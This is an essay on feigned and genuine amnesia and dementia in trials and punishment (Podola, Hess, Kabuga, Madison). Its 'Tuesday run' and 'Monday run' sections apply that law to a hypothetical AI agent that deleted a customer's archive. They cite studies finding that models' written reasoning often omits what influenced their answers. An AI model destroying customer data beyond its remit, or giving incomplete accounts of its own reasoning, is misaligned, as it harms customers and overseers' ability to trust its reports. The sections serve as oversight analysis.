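Podola was a German-born photographer and thief who came to London in May 1959. He stole furs and jewellery from an American model and offered to sell them back to her, and she told the police. On 13 July Detective Sergeant Raymond Purdy tried to arrest him, and Podola shot him dead in the entrance to a block of flats. Police broke into Podola's hotel room three days later. He said they had beaten him, but they said the door had hit his head. He claimed to remember nothing before 17 July, the day after his arrest.

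Podola's barrister, Frederick Lawton, argued that he had hysterical amnesia, a loss of memory caused by emotional shock. B. J. Brown's case note *R. v. Podola* (1960) reports that Lawton compared Podola's mind to a railway engine that had shed a carriage and kept going. Lawton said the carriage held events that Podola found repugnant, and that his fear during the arrest had uncoupled it. The prosecution replied that Podola, who would hang if convicted, was faking for "the strongest motive in the world", as The Press reported in *Podola Defence Rests Case* (1959).

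The hearing on Podola's fitness to stand trial took nine days. According to The Press' *Podola to Be Tried* (1959), the jury deliberated for nearly three and a half hours before finding him sane and fit. A second jury took 38 minutes to convict him of murder.

The trial judge had ruled that the defence must prove the loss of memory on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it was more likely than not. The Press quoted him as demanding proof beyond reasonable doubt, but its report is probably garbled, because the appeal judges upheld the lower standard. If the jurors had thought it equally likely that Podola was faking or telling the truth, he would still have had to stand trial. Some older English decisions pointed the other way, so the Home Secretary referred the question to the Court of Criminal Appeal. Five judges held that whoever claims to be unfit for trial must prove it.

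The appeal court also concluded that even a genuine loss of memory would not have made Podola too insane to be tried, in a passage quoted in *Regina v Podola*, a summary of the judgment. The test, from the 1836 case of a man named Pritchard, was whether the prisoner had enough intellect to "comprehend" the proceedings and make a proper defence. Lord Parker, the Lord Chief Justice, took "comprehend" to mean no more than "understand". The first jury had therefore spent nine days on whether Podola's amnesia was real, a question that, in the appeal court's view, could not have stopped the trial.

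Brown thought this reading too narrow. He argued that a man who has forgotten the events can follow his trial only as a spectator would, and probably cannot tell his lawyers what they need to defend him properly. The prosecution had warned that every drunk or concussed driver would claim amnesia. Brown answered that few would, because a court could detain an unfit defendant indefinitely, perhaps for life, and only someone facing the gallows would take that risk. He also objected that the prosecution's argument assumes a defendant with amnesia is guilty, when what he has forgotten might clear him.

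Podola was hanged in November 1959. He reportedly confessed his guilt, which supports the first jury's finding, though a man can accept that he did something without remembering it. English judges have kept the ruling, and the Court of Appeal quoted it as good law in *Moyle v R* (2008). Peter Moyle, the appellant, had not raised the question of fitness at his murder trial. Psychiatrists later concluded that he had been hiding delusions, partly because he feared that the court would execute him for witchcraft. Defendants can therefore mislead a court by feigning a mental disorder or by hiding one, and Hess may have done both.

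### Hess at Nuremberg

Hess flew to Scotland in May 1941 with peace proposals that he said Hitler would accept, and the British held him until the war ended. In custody he believed people were poisoning him, attempted suicide, and seemed to lose his memory for long periods. By November 1945, awaiting trial with other Nazi leaders, he said he could remember almost nothing of his earlier life.

Psychiatrists from Britain, the Soviet Union, France and the United States examined Hess, and none thought him insane. The British doctors, whose report is in the record of the International Military Tribunal (1945), thought he could largely follow the trial but would have difficulty making his defence. The American and French doctors told the Tribunal that he had hysteria with some memory loss, and that he was also consciously exaggerating the loss to protect himself from examination. The Soviet doctors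 also found both an unconscious and a deliberate element, and said his memory might return once the trial began. The doctors wanted to question him under a sedative, but according to *The Illness of Rudolf Hess* (1972), which reprints their reports, he refused and said he would accept treatment only after the trial.

The Tribunal heard arguments on Hess's fitness on 30 November. His lawyer, von Rohrscheidt, explained Hess's refusal of treatment partly by saying that he had always favoured natural remedies. Robert Jackson, the American chief prosecutor, replied that Hess could evidently remember his views on medicine under the Nazis, but his memory went bad whenever anyone asked about something criminal. Von Rohrscheidt answered that he knew about the remedies himself and had not learned of them from Hess. His remark was therefore not evidence of what Hess remembered.

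Hess then asked to speak and told the Tribunal that his memory would "again respond to the outside world" and that his reasons for simulating the loss had been "of a tactical nature". He said he had also deceived his own lawyer. The next morning, according to the International Military Tribunal's *Tenth Day* (1945), the judges ruled that he could stand trial.

The prison psychologist, G. M. Gilbert, gave a different explanation in the International Military Tribunal's *Report of Prison Psychologist on Mental Competence of Defendant Hess* (1946). He had no doubt that Hess's amnesia had been almost complete when the trial began. Just before the hearing, he challenged Hess by telling him that the court might exclude him as incompetent. Hess seemed startled, recovered his memory that day, and claimed he had been faking. Gilbert wrote that Hess later admitted to him that he had made this claim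 to save face. Hess's memory was in order through December and January, then failed again, and by March he was forgetting each day's events. As it began to fail, he worried that nobody would believe him this time.

Others at the prison disagreed. According to the Evening Post's *Hess's Story* (1945), the psychiatrist Major Kelly and the senior medical officer thought the amnesia was deliberate, but that years of purposeful forgetting had left Hess truly unable to recall some events. *The Psychopath in Power*, the Spectator's review of the psychiatrists' book on the case, describes the psychiatrists as unanimous that the amnesia was genuine, but omits that several of them had reported exaggeration.

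Gilbert's explanation seems more likely, because a man who had just announced that he was faking had little to gain by faking again. It also fits the Soviet doctors' account that Hess, while in England, once wrote that he was simulating and later became amnesic again. But it rests partly on Hess's private retraction, and he was an unreliable witness. In *Condition of Hess*, a newspaper report from that December, Gilbert asks whether the loss had really been faked, and Hess answers that maybe he just hadn't tried to remember.

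The judges never decided whether Hess's amnesia was real. In their final judgment, which TracesOfWar reproduces, they accepted that his loss of memory "may be true". It had not been a reason to stop the trial, because nothing showed that he misunderstood the charges or couldn't defend himself, and nobody suggested that he had been insane when he acted. They convicted him on two of the four counts, for his part in preparing and supporting Germany's wars of aggression.

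### How many claims are false?

Researchers have found it easier to count claims of amnesia than to check them. In the studies that Tysse collects, the share of accused murderers who claim amnesia ranges from 10% to 70%. One study found 25% to 45% among people convicted of homicide. Another found 60% among patients on a forensic psychiatry ward who had killed someone, but that was only 18 of 30 people. Patients on such a ward already have a psychiatric problem or a lawyer who suspects one, so their rate is a poor guide to the rate among killers in general. Some studies also count people who claim to have forgotten only part of the event.

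Tysse reports that researchers presume at least 20% of the claims are false and think the true share may be much higher, though for most defendants nobody can check. One reason for suspicion is that people who witness extreme violence seldom forget it, so it is doubtful that shock often erases the memory of committing it. Drink, drugs and head injuries are more plausible causes. Another study found that offenders with earlier arrests claim amnesia more often, and its researchers suggest these offenders have learned that claiming it helps them. But people with many arrests may also drink more and have more head injuries, which could cause real amnesia.

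Jurors may believe claims of amnesia more readily than researchers do. In an experiment that Tysse cites, an expert testified that an offender had completely forgotten a crime involving drugs and strong emotion, and more than 70% of participants found this highly plausible.

### Fifty questions with two answers

Psychologists can sometimes catch a false claim of amnesia with symptom validity testing. The examiner writes questions about the crime, each with one true and one false answer that look equally plausible to someone who knows nothing about it. The suspect must choose an answer every time, even if he says he is guessing. Podola, for example, might have been asked whether the entrance hall had a tiled or a wooden floor.

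Someone who truly remembers nothing can only guess, so on 50 two-choice questions he should get about 25 right, and usually between 18 and 32. All 2⁵⁰ patterns of right and wrong answers are equally likely, so the probability of getting exactly k right is the number of patterns with k right answers divided by 2⁵⁰. Adding these probabilities for every score from 0 to 15 gives about 0.0033, or 0.3%. A man who scores 15 or less has probably recognised many of the right answers and avoided them to look ignorant, without realising how often a guess would be right.

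The test is much better at catching people than at clearing them. Suppose 1,000 defendants claim amnesia, 200 of them are lying, and a quarter of the liars avoid the right answers so heavily that they score 15 or less. That makes 50 liars, along with about three of the 800 honest people who were unlucky, so a low score is strong evidence. But the other 150 liars pass, perhaps because they tossed a mental coin, and they make up about 16% of everyone who passes. The test has lowered the suspicion against those people only from 20% to 16%. (The figure of a quarter is made up for the illustration.)

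The examiner should also try the questions on people who know nothing of the case, because if most of them guess that the floor was tiled, the odds on that question are not even. A culprit who never noticed the floor can only guess, even if his memory is intact. The examiner must also ask early, since after nine days in court Podola would have heard most of the answers. A defendant with real amnesia who had read the police file could even score below chance by deliberately choosing wrong answers, much as the American and French doctors thought Hess was exaggerating a real loss.

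### Checking the Tuesday run

None of these sources deals with software, so what follows is inference. On Tuesday the manager of the hosting firm asks why the agent deleted the Hartley archive, and the run answers that it has no record of Monday. The manager can check this by reading the text that the harness sent to the model. If it contains nothing about Monday, and the weights haven't changed, the run has no information about Monday beyond what his question revealed. Podola's jury could only listen to him and to the doctors, and nobody could examine Hess's brain in this way.

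He has to read the final text, including everything the harness added. A settings page that shows memory as switched off is weaker evidence, because a plugin may insert old notes just before each reply, and a provider may add an earlier conversation from its own storage. He should also check which files the run opened. A run with access to the server might find Monday's log there and describe the deletion accurately, and he could then mistake a document it had just read for a memory, much as Jackson mistook the source of the remark about remedies. He could also make the opposite mistake, because under Perrier and Bennett's distinction between stored and active information, a run can truthfully report having no record of Monday while there is an unopened memory file about Monday in the next folder.

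Training is harder to rule out. If the developer trains the model further on Monday's log, something about the deletion may end up in the weights, where nobody can read it as text. A firm that runs the model on its own machines can check whether the weight files from the two days are identical, but one that rents the model has to rely on the provider's word that the version is the same.

If the weights may have changed, the manager is closer to the position of Podola's jury, and a forced-choice test becomes useful. He could ask fifty different questions, such as whether the archive was last modified in March or October. They should concern things the Monday run came across rather than things it chose to do. If he asks which folder the agent opened first, the Tuesday run may well be right without any information from Monday, because models with the same or nearly the same weights tend to make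 the same choices. He can measure this by putting the same questions to the old version of the model, with nothing about Monday in its context window. An examiner can't make this comparison with a defendant, whose brain from before the crime is not available for testing. Asking one question fifty times wouldn't give him fifty independent guesses, since runs of one model often guess alike.

The run's own statement that it remembers nothing is weak evidence. Researchers at Anthropic tested how well models report what has influenced them by giving them multiple-choice questions with a hint to the answer in the text (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. So a run may use a line from a memory file and not mention the file when it explains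 its answer.

A model can also claim words it did not choose. Jack Lindsey, also of Anthropic, tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) by inserting words into a model's reply and then asking whether it had meant them. The model usually called them an accident. When he also planted the matching concept in the model's earlier internal activity, it tended to accept the words as its own and offer a reason for them. The paper found that models have some ability to notice planted concepts, but the best did so only about a fifth of the time. Both studies used models that have since been replaced, and newer ones may do better. Still, a manager who has the harness's text does not need to rely on what the run reports.

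The burden of proof should also fall differently in the agent's case. English judges put it on Podola, who was claiming the amnesia and knew better than anyone whether it was real. Neither the Tuesday run nor Mrs Hartley can produce the harness's records or verify the model's weights. The firm and the provider hold that evidence, and they might also gain from a false claim that nothing about Monday survives. If her lawyer asks whether the agent still has access to Monday's work, it makes sense to require them to show that it doesn't.

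## Félicien Kabuga: a trial stopped by dementia

Podola and Hess stood trial because their judges thought a man could defend himself without remembering his past. Dementia can take away much more than memories of the past. Five months into Félicien Kabuga's trial for genocide, the doctors agreed that he could no longer follow it. The judges then had to decide whether a court may keep examining the allegations against a man it cannot try.

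Kabuga was a rich Rwandan businessman whose daughter had married the president's son. In April 1994 someone shot down the president's plane, and over the next 100 days Hutu extremists, with help from the army and police, killed about 800,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. According to Pan-African News Wire's *Rwandan Genocide Suspect Kabuga Dies in Custody in The Hague* (2026), which reprints an Associated Press report, prosecutors accused Kabuga of arming and training militias. They also said he helped set up and fund RTLM, a radio station that incited the killing and sometimes broadcast where Tutsis could be found. The charges included genocide, incitement to genocide, conspiracy to commit genocide, extermination and murder. He pleaded not guilty.

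The UN tribunal for Rwanda indicted Kabuga in 1997, but he stayed in hiding until his arrest near Paris in May 2020. By then the tribunal had closed and its unfinished cases had passed to a successor, the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals (IRMCT).

### Three doctors and seven abilities

Two forensic psychiatrists disagreed about Kabuga's mental state before the trial, according to the trial chamber's ruling of 6 June 2023 (IRMCT, 2023). Henry Kennedy thought his mental decline was limited and that he could take part with help. Gillian Mezey thought he had moderate to severe dementia. The judges found neither more convincing, and because the defence had to prove unfitness, as in Podola's case, the trial went ahead. It opened in September 2022 and sat for two hours a day, three days a week. Kabuga could watch by video from the UN detention unit.

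The judges also asked the two psychiatrists and a neurologist, Patrick Cras, to report regularly on Kabuga. By March 2023 all three, including Kennedy, who had changed his mind, agreed that Kabuga had dementia, that it would get worse, and that no arrangement could make him fit for trial. He could no longer follow a conversation at normal speed, and the doctors often had to remind him why they were asking a question. He said he wanted the trial to end, and that he would like to go on living in the detention unit if it did. Neither Kennedy nor Cras thought he was faking, which Cras called "quite rare to non-existent" in dementia.

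The test came from the case of Pavle Strugar, which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia decided in 2008. It asks whether the accused, with a lawyer's help, can take part in his trial in a meaningful way, and it lists seven abilities to consider:

1. entering a plea
2. understanding the nature of the charges
3. understanding the course of the proceedings
4. understanding the details of the evidence
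5. instructing a lawyer
6. understanding the consequences of the proceedings
7. testifying

The doctors thought Kabuga still had the first, second and sixth capacities, but only superficially. He knew what genocide meant and that he would face a heavy penalty if convicted, but he couldn't answer further questions about the charges.

The list does not include remembering the crime, but the judges held that a trial this complex required "at a minimum, a functioning memory". Kabuga had to be able to retain information for a time, process it and express a view on it. The case included evidence from 103 witnesses and hundreds of tapes of RTLM broadcasts. Wilson, who had forgotten only the robberies, would have met this standard. The standard sounds stricter than the English directions in *R v M (John)*, but notes could not have helped Kabuga.

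Prosecutors objected that this standard was too high, since it is a lawyer's job to digest complicated evidence for his client. In the IRMCT's *Decision on Appeals of Further Decision on Félicien Kabuga's Fitness* (2023), the appeals judges agreed that an accused need not understand his case as a lawyer would, but he must be able to consult his lawyer, which Kabuga could not do.

One trial judge, Mustapha El Baaj, thought the last medical examinations were too superficial to rely on. Kabuga had recently had influenza and pneumonia, refused to wear his hearing aid and had an unfamiliar interpreter, and Cras thought one of the tests had lasted about thirty seconds. These are fair criticisms of that set of examinations, but Mezey had diagnosed dementia a year earlier. The doctors also relied on medical records and on care staff who had seen him become less able to look after himself. A brain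 scan in June 2023 showed a past stroke and significant loss of brain tissue. The appeals chamber upheld the finding that he was unfit.

### Proof without a conviction

The tribunal had no rule on what to do next. The defence wanted the judges to end or suspend the case and release Kabuga. The trial chamber refused to end it, partly because national courts that do so can often commit the defendant to a hospital under mental health laws, which an international court cannot do. International courts had usually suspended such trials, but nearly all of those defendants had a realistic chance of recovering.

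Over El Baaj's dissent, the trial chamber chose what it called an "alternative finding procedure", which would resemble a trial as closely as possible and could end in an acquittal but not a conviction. Prosecutors would still have to prove each charge beyond reasonable doubt, including Kabuga's state of mind. He could attend if he was able to, but the hearings would not require his presence.

The judges reasoned that an indefinite suspension would deny an accused man the chance to clear his name and leave survivors without any findings. They added that Kabuga had helped cause the problem by evading justice for more than two decades, so it would be unfair to put his wish to end the trial ahead of the survivors' needs. This is the tracing argument the courts used against Majewski. It has some force, since a man who goes into hiding in his sixties can foresee that he may be too old to stand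 trial when the police find him. But, as with the drunk defendants whom Judge Leventhal compared to Wilson, blaming him for the gap would not make the findings more reliable.

El Baaj would have continued the ordinary trial with more support. He cited the UN committee on disability rights, which holds that declaring people unfit for trial deprives them of due process, and he thought a separate procedure for disabled defendants was discriminatory. The historian Lucy Gaynor, who had followed the trial, called the plan "absurd as a solution", according to the justice news site's feature *Félicien Kabuga, the last judgment*.

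### Why the appeals chamber refused

On 7 August 2023 the appeals chamber rejected the plan, mainly because the tribunal's statute provides for trials, appeals and reviews, and a judge's discretion to manage a trial does not extend to replacing it. Some national courts can hold such hearings because their legislatures passed laws allowing them. Only the UN Security Council could change the tribunal's statute.

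The appeals judges also thought the plan would strip Kabuga of protections. A court can sometimes limit an accused person's right to be present at his trial, but they held that it can do so only if he is fit to stand trial. Under the tribunal's rules, proof of a charge beyond reasonable doubt must lead to a conviction. The plan would have let the court find the charges proved without convicting Kabuga, and since only convicted people and prosecutors can appeal, he could not have challenged the findings. It was also unclear whether the rule against trying someone twice would protect him.

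These last reasons show why the trial chamber was wrong to claim that it was acting for Kabuga's benefit. A public finding that he had committed genocide, with no right of appeal, would have amounted to a conviction. However, the appeals chamber instead suspended the trial indefinitely, which left him accused with no prospect of an acquittal. It told the trial chamber to prioritize his release and warned that the difficulty of finding a country to take him could not justify keeping him in detention.

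The trial chamber suspended Kabuga's case in September 2023 (Tasamba, 2026, *Rwandan genocide suspect Felicien Kabuga dies in Netherlands*), but he never left custody. Rwanda offered to take him, but he feared mistreatment there, and the authorities found no other country that would accept him. He died in a hospital in The Hague in May 2026, aged about 91. His lawyer, Emmanuel Altit, said that holding him had long served no judicial purpose. The tribunal appointed a judge, Alphons Orie, to investigate the death. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), the report was released on 6 July and described the expensive round-the-clock medical care Kabuga had received during his six years in UN custody.

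Survivors got neither a completed trial nor judicial findings. *Genocide survivors disappointed by UN court ruling on Kabuga*, in The New Times, reports that Philbert Gakwenzire, president of the survivors' organisation Ibuka, said the appeals ruling had "shocked" them. Yolande Mukakasana, who lost her whole family, had told reporters when the trial opened that the killers murdered people of Kabuga's age in their beds. The allAfrica article calls him a *génocidaire*, but no court ever found that he was one, so his lawyers can truthfully say that he died legally innocent.

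### Ieng Thirith

The trial chamber knew of only one earlier international defendant in a similar position. Ieng Thirith was minister of social affairs under the Khmer Rouge, whose rule over Cambodia from 1975 to 1979 killed well over a million people. A UN-backed court in Phnom Penh charged her with genocide and crimes against humanity, but in November 2011 that court's trial chamber found her unfit to stand trial because of dementia.

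Her judges considered the same seven abilities. They found that she had lost so much long-term and short-term memory that she could not follow the proceedings well enough to instruct her lawyers or help in her own defence. As with Kabuga, memory mattered because the other abilities depended on it. The judges did not hold that she had to remember the 1970s to be fit.

The Khmer Rouge tribunal's senior judges at first ordered treatment for Ieng Thirith in the hope that she would recover. When it failed, they suspended the case in December 2012 and placed her under supervision instead of keeping her in prison. The IRMCT trial chamber noted that they had surveyed national laws that allow findings without a conviction, but that apparently neither side had asked for such a hearing. She died in 2015 without a verdict.

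### The English jury

A 1991 Act of Parliament lets English courts decide whether a defendant who is unfit for trial did what the prosecution alleges, which Kabuga's judges could not do. Before then, a court could send an unfit defendant to hospital without anyone deciding this. Now, once a judge has found the defendant unfit on doctors' evidence, a jury decides whether he "did the act or made the omission charged". If the jurors are not sure, they acquit him. If they are sure, they record that finding, which isn't a conviction, and the judge can order hospital treatment or supervision, or discharge him.

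The jury considers the act and mostly leaves out what the defendant intended. This works well enough for a stabbing but badly for a crime that depends largely on the defendant's state of mind. If a confused man walks out of a pub with someone else's coat, witnesses can prove that he took it, but they may not know whether he thought it was his. Kabuga's case would have been harder still, because paying for a radio station is lawful and would be a crime only because of what he knew and wanted when he paid.

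The trial chamber therefore required proof of Kabuga's state of mind. It followed the Law Commission for England and Wales, which had recommended in 2016 that English courts do the same, partly because a defendant loses some defences if the court cannot consider what he intended. Parliament had not adopted the change by the time of Kabuga's ruling. Countries also differ on the standard of proof. England and Scotland require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while New Zealand and South Africa accept proof that the allegation is more likely than not to be true.

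Such a hearing is valuable to victims because they can testify, defence lawyers test the evidence, and an independent body says publicly what happened. It also protects an innocent defendant, who might otherwise spend years in a hospital or under suspicion for something he did not do.

The objection is that nobody answers the charge. If a witness testified that Kabuga had promised money to a militia at a meeting in Kigali, and only Kabuga knew that he had been in another town that day, his lawyers would be as badly placed to question the witness as Atkins's lawyer was to question the officers. The problem is worse when the court also considers intent, because the accused's own account matters most on that question. The English jury's narrow question denies the defendant some defences, but the trial chamber's broader question would have required explanations that Kabuga could no longer give.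 El Baaj pointed out that the Law Commission itself regards an ordinary trial as best for everyone whenever the defendant can manage one.

### Findings about the Monday run

None of these courts considered software, so applying their reasoning to an agent is an inference. If the manager of the hosting firm tested the Tuesday run on the seven abilities, it would do much better than Kabuga, and Monday's log would help it more than any transcript could have helped him. Leaving aside whether a model really understands anything, the run with that log would clearly fail only on the last ability, testifying, as Wilson did.

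An agent could be unfit for trial, as Kabuga was, if its model was too weak to follow a long log. The manager would then give the log to a better model, since he does not have to question the one that did the damage. So unfitness, which stops an English court from convicting, is not a good reason to go without a verdict on an agent.

An inquiry that makes findings of fact but gives no verdict on the agent also avoids two other problems. A conviction normally leads to a sentence, but the Monday run is over and the Tuesday run deleted nothing. Whether a model can be guilty at all is also an open question, and Mrs Hartley shouldn't have to wait for an answer to learn what happened to her contracts.

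The inquiry should go beyond the English jury's question of whether the accused did the act. The log shows the delete command, so answering that question would take a minute and tell Mrs Hartley almost nothing. She needs to know whether the agent had recognised the archive as a customer's during the run and whether some file had misled it. These are the nearest equivalents of the questions about Kabuga's state of mind. The inquiry can pursue them without the agent's testimony, by using the log and repeating the run.

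For the same reason, it matters less that the agent cannot answer the charge. But findings about an agent soon become findings about people, such as the manager who did not set up a block on customers' folders or the developer who wrote the harness. These people can remember what they decided and why, and they should have the chance to reply before the findings are final. Otherwise they would face what worried the appeals chamber, a damaging finding they had no way to challenge.

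After finding that "the agent deleted it", the firm would still have to decide whether to block deletions, compensate Mrs Hartley and warn the developer, just as an English judge still has to decide what to do about the defendant after the jury's finding. The firm might prefer to end its inquiry there, because the finding sounds like an answer, or to switch the agent off and close the complaint. Switching it off would leave Mrs Hartley much as the suspension of Kabuga's case left the survivors, and nobody would find out whether the replacement is likely to do the same thing.

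The inquiry's independence also matters, because the hosting firm would be investigating itself, whereas Kabuga's judges had no stake in what they might find. For a lost archive, it may be enough to give Mrs Hartley's lawyer the full log and let an engineer she chooses repeat the run. Larger incidents need outside investigators, such as those who examined the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

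## Vernon Madison: punishment for a forgotten murder

Vernon Madison developed dementia on death row, about thirty years after an Alabama jury had found him guilty of murder, whereas Kabuga developed it before any court could convict him. The judges in Madison's case therefore had to decide whether the state could execute a man who said he did not remember his crime, rather than whether he could defend himself at trial.

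The U.S. Supreme Court's *Madison v. Alabama* (2019) sets out the facts. In 1985 Madison killed Julius Schulte, a police officer in Mobile, during a domestic dispute. He later had a series of strokes, including major ones in 2015 and 2016, and doctors diagnosed vascular dementia, which is caused by poor blood flow to the brain. He became confused and disoriented, and his memory deteriorated. According to *Vernon Madison, Alabama Death Row Prisoner with Dementia, Has Died* (2020), published by the Equal Justice Initiative, which represented him, he was also legally blind and could not walk without a frame.

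### The earlier rulings

In *Ford v. Wainwright* (1986) the US Supreme Court held that the Eighth Amendment, which forbids cruel and unusual punishments, bars a state from executing a prisoner who has "lost his sanity" since being sentenced. Alvin Ford had paranoid schizophrenia and pervasive delusions. The justices reasoned that executing someone who can't understand his crime or his punishment offends humanity. They also thought such an execution has no retributive value, because the prisoner can't grasp the community's judgement on him.

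*Ford* left open how much a prisoner must understand. In *Panetti v. Quarterman* (2007), the case of another man with severe delusions, the Court held that a state may not execute a prisoner whose mental illness leaves him without a "rational understanding" of why it is executing him. He must be able to grasp the link between his crime and his punishment.

Madison's lawyers relied on both cases at a hearing in Alabama in 2016, where two psychologists disagreed about him. John Goff, the defence's expert, said that Madison understood what an execution was but not why Alabama wanted to execute him, and that he had no memory of the murder. Karl Kirkland, whom the court had appointed, said that Madison could discuss his case accurately and seemed to understand his position. Kirkland reported no sign of delusions, but he did not mention the dementia. The judge accepted Kirkland's view and found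 Madison competent. (A state board later suspended Kirkland's licence, after the authorities began investigating whether he had committed drug offences.)

Madison then turned to the federal courts, which under a 1996 statute can overturn a state court's ruling only if it was unreasonable. In *Dunn v. Madison* (2017) the Supreme Court ruled against him because no earlier decision had clearly established that forgetting a crime is enough to prevent an execution. The justices said they were not deciding whether it should be enough. Alabama set a new execution date in 2018, and the state judge again found Madison competent, this time in a single sentence. The Supreme Court halted the execution on the scheduled day and agreed to hear the case. In this appeal it did not have to defer to the state court.

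### Understanding without remembering

By the time the Supreme Court heard the case, Madison's lawyer had conceded that forgetting the murder did not by itself protect him from execution, and Alabama had conceded that dementia could protect a prisoner as much as delusions could. In February 2019 the Court agreed with both concessions by five votes to three, with Justice Brett Kavanaugh taking no part.

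Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, compared forgetting a crime to forgetting your first day at school. Most people don't remember that day, but if your mother told you years later that you had been sent home for hitting a classmate, you would have no trouble following the story. In the same way, a man who blacked out a murder can learn that he committed it and understand why the state wants to punish him. The test in *Panetti* concerns that understanding, so someone who has lost only the memory of his crime can still pass it.

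Her example shows that a person can understand an act without remembering it, but it makes the understanding look easier than it often is. A child believes her mother, who has no reason to invent the story, and little depends on it. Madison had to rely on officials who wanted to execute him, and he had to follow their account with a damaged brain.

Kagan allowed that memory loss still counts if it combines with other impairments to stop a prisoner understanding his punishment. For example, he may have trouble keeping any new memories, so that he soon forgets what people tell him about the crime. Robert Wilson, who had forgotten the robberies but remembered each day of his trial on the next, would easily have passed her test, while H.M. might well have failed it. But Kagan did not say how long the understanding has to last. If a chaplain explains the sentence every morning and the prisoner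 always forgets it by lunch, it is unclear whether he would count as understanding it for an execution that evening.

The second holding is that the diagnosis doesn't matter. Dementia and delusions can each destroy a prisoner's understanding of his sentence, but milder forms of either may leave it intact, so a judge has to examine what the illness has done to the particular prisoner. Judge Wright had taken the same approach to Wilson's competence to stand trial, refusing to make it depend on a mental disease.

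The Court left open whether Madison himself understood why he was to be executed. It sent the case back because it could not tell whether the Alabama judge had known that dementia, like delusions, could make a prisoner incompetent to be executed. The state had repeatedly stressed that Madison was not delusional, and the judge had relied on the expert who ignored the dementia.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, wrote in dissent that the decision "makes a mockery of our Rules". He said Madison's lawyers had persuaded the Court to hear one question, whether a state may execute a man who can't remember his crime, then dropped it and argued another. Kagan replied that their petition had also asked about dementia that prevents a prisoner from understanding his execution. Alito thought the state judge had applied the right test in 2016, and he suspected that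 the majority doubted the judge's finding about Madison.

Alito had a point about the petition, which mostly concerned memory. But the judge's 2016 order stated the test correctly without discussing how dementia had affected Madison's understanding, so the majority had good reason to want a new hearing. The justices did not disagree about forgetting. Alito wrote that the argument Madison's lawyer had abandoned would probably have failed.

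The judge at the new hearing would have had to weigh strong medical evidence. Psychiatric News' *Court Directs Alabama to Reconsider Competency of Defendant With Dementia* reports that the American psychiatric and psychological associations had told the Court that Madison's illness severely impaired his ability to process the explanations people gave him. But he died on death row in February 2020, aged 69, before his case could go any further, the Associated Press' *Alabama inmate spared by dementia argument dies on death row* reports.

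### What each purpose of punishment needs

*Madison* protects prisoners only from execution. Most prisoners with dementia are serving ordinary sentences. New York opened a special prison unit for them, and officials there said some no longer remembered their crimes. In *Should the Late Stage Demented be Punished for Past Crimes?*, Dufner (2012) asks whether any of the usual reasons for punishment justifies keeping people in prison once they are mostly bedridden and no longer recognise their families.

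One reason is incapacitation, or preventing an offender from doing more harm. This can work even if the prisoner remembers and understands nothing, but he has to be dangerous. Dufner points out that people with late-stage dementia may set off for the door and forget why before they reach it, so they can hardly plan a crime. Some do become aggressive, but dementia often changes people's characters, so violent offenders may become calm and people who were always calm may become violent. If aggression justified locking up patients with dementia, it would also justify locking up patients who had never broken the law.

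A punishment deters an offender only if he understands it and remembers it well enough to fear another, but it can deter other people as long as they understand it. Dufner doubts that keeping patients with late-stage dementia in prison deters anyone, because a patient who can't tell a prison from a nursing home loses little by staying there. A thirty-year-old robber is unlikely to be put off by the prospect of being held in that state. Execution might frighten him more, but he would hardly count on dementia to save him from it, so sparing prisoners like Madison probably does little to weaken deterrence.

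An offender can reform without remembering his crime, but he must be able to learn. Wilson could have read the evidence, accepted that he had robbed Gerald Fells and resolved to live differently. He would then have had to remember that resolution, which a man with H.M.'s amnesia could not do.

The philosopher Antony Duff holds that punishment should communicate with the offender and seek a response from him. On this view the prisoner has to understand why the state is punishing him, as in *Panetti*. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that punishment expresses society's condemnation of the crime. If the audience is the public, a prisoner's dementia need not matter. Keeping an old war criminal in prison shows the survivors that their country still condemns what he did, whether or not he knows where he is.

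Dufner objects that a state could then go on punishing people in a coma, or bury a dead prisoner in a special prison graveyard, since this too would send the public a message. She concludes that the offender must be able to understand the condemnation. Someone could reply that dishonouring a murderer's grave does express something, and that some people would approve. Her better answer is that a state also expresses its values by showing the dying the compassion it accuses the murderer of having lacked. If the state punishes a prisoner who can't understand the punishment, the public may learn more about the state than about the crime.

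### Does guilt fade with memory?

Retribution is the hardest purpose of punishment to assess when the offender has forgotten the crime. Retributivists hold that an offender deserves punishment for what he did, and later events can't change what he did. Birch (2000), in *Memory and Punishment*, nevertheless argues that an offender stays responsible only while he remembers the act, himself and his life at the time. Without those memories he isn't responsible, even if his character and beliefs haven't changed and he remembers nearly everything else. Birch would therefore have excused Wilson, whom the judges thought the state could try, and would presumably have held him responsible again if Wilson's memory had returned.

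According to Bernecker, Birch makes an exception for people who cause their own forgetting. The exception is sensible but awkward for Birch's theory. If responsibility requires memory, it is unclear how someone who destroyed his own memories can still be responsible. Tracing the blame back to his taking a forgetting pill would make him responsible for taking the pill, but Birch needs him to be responsible for the crime.

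*Amnesia and Punishment* (2024) rejects the view that amnesia reduces what an offender deserves, partly because offenders could then manipulate their own punishment. It attributes our discomfort at punishing amnesiacs to reasons for mercy. Someone who can't recover his motives can't fully understand how he brought the punishment on himself, or fit the crime into the story of his life. This seems a better explanation than Birch's because it lets a judge show mercy to a man who lost his memory in an accident and refuse it to one who took a pill to forget, without claiming that guilt depends on memory.

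Guilt may still fade for other reasons. In *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, Khoury and Matheson argue that blameworthiness can diminish with time. They dispute the common assumption that someone who was once to blame for an act is always to blame for it, which they think amounts to claiming that being the same person is enough to keep the blame, however much the person has changed. Many people would accept that a man who robbed a shop at eighteen and is a different sort of person at seventy is less to blame, even if he remembers the robbery perfectly. So memory may matter less in itself than as one of several links between the old man and the young one.

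The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed something similar in 1984. He distinguished direct psychological links, such as remembering an act, from overlapping chains of such links, like the one between Reid's old general and the boy. Parfit wrote that a convict deserves less punishment if he has few direct links to himself at the time of the crime, and perhaps none if the links are very weak. Dufner points out that he is inconsistent about which kind of connection matters more. She supports direct links with the example of two patients with early dementia who clearly remember their crimes. One of them has also forgotten a period some years after the crime. Nobody would think this made him less deserving of punishment, so she concludes that deserving punishment does not depend on an unbroken chain.

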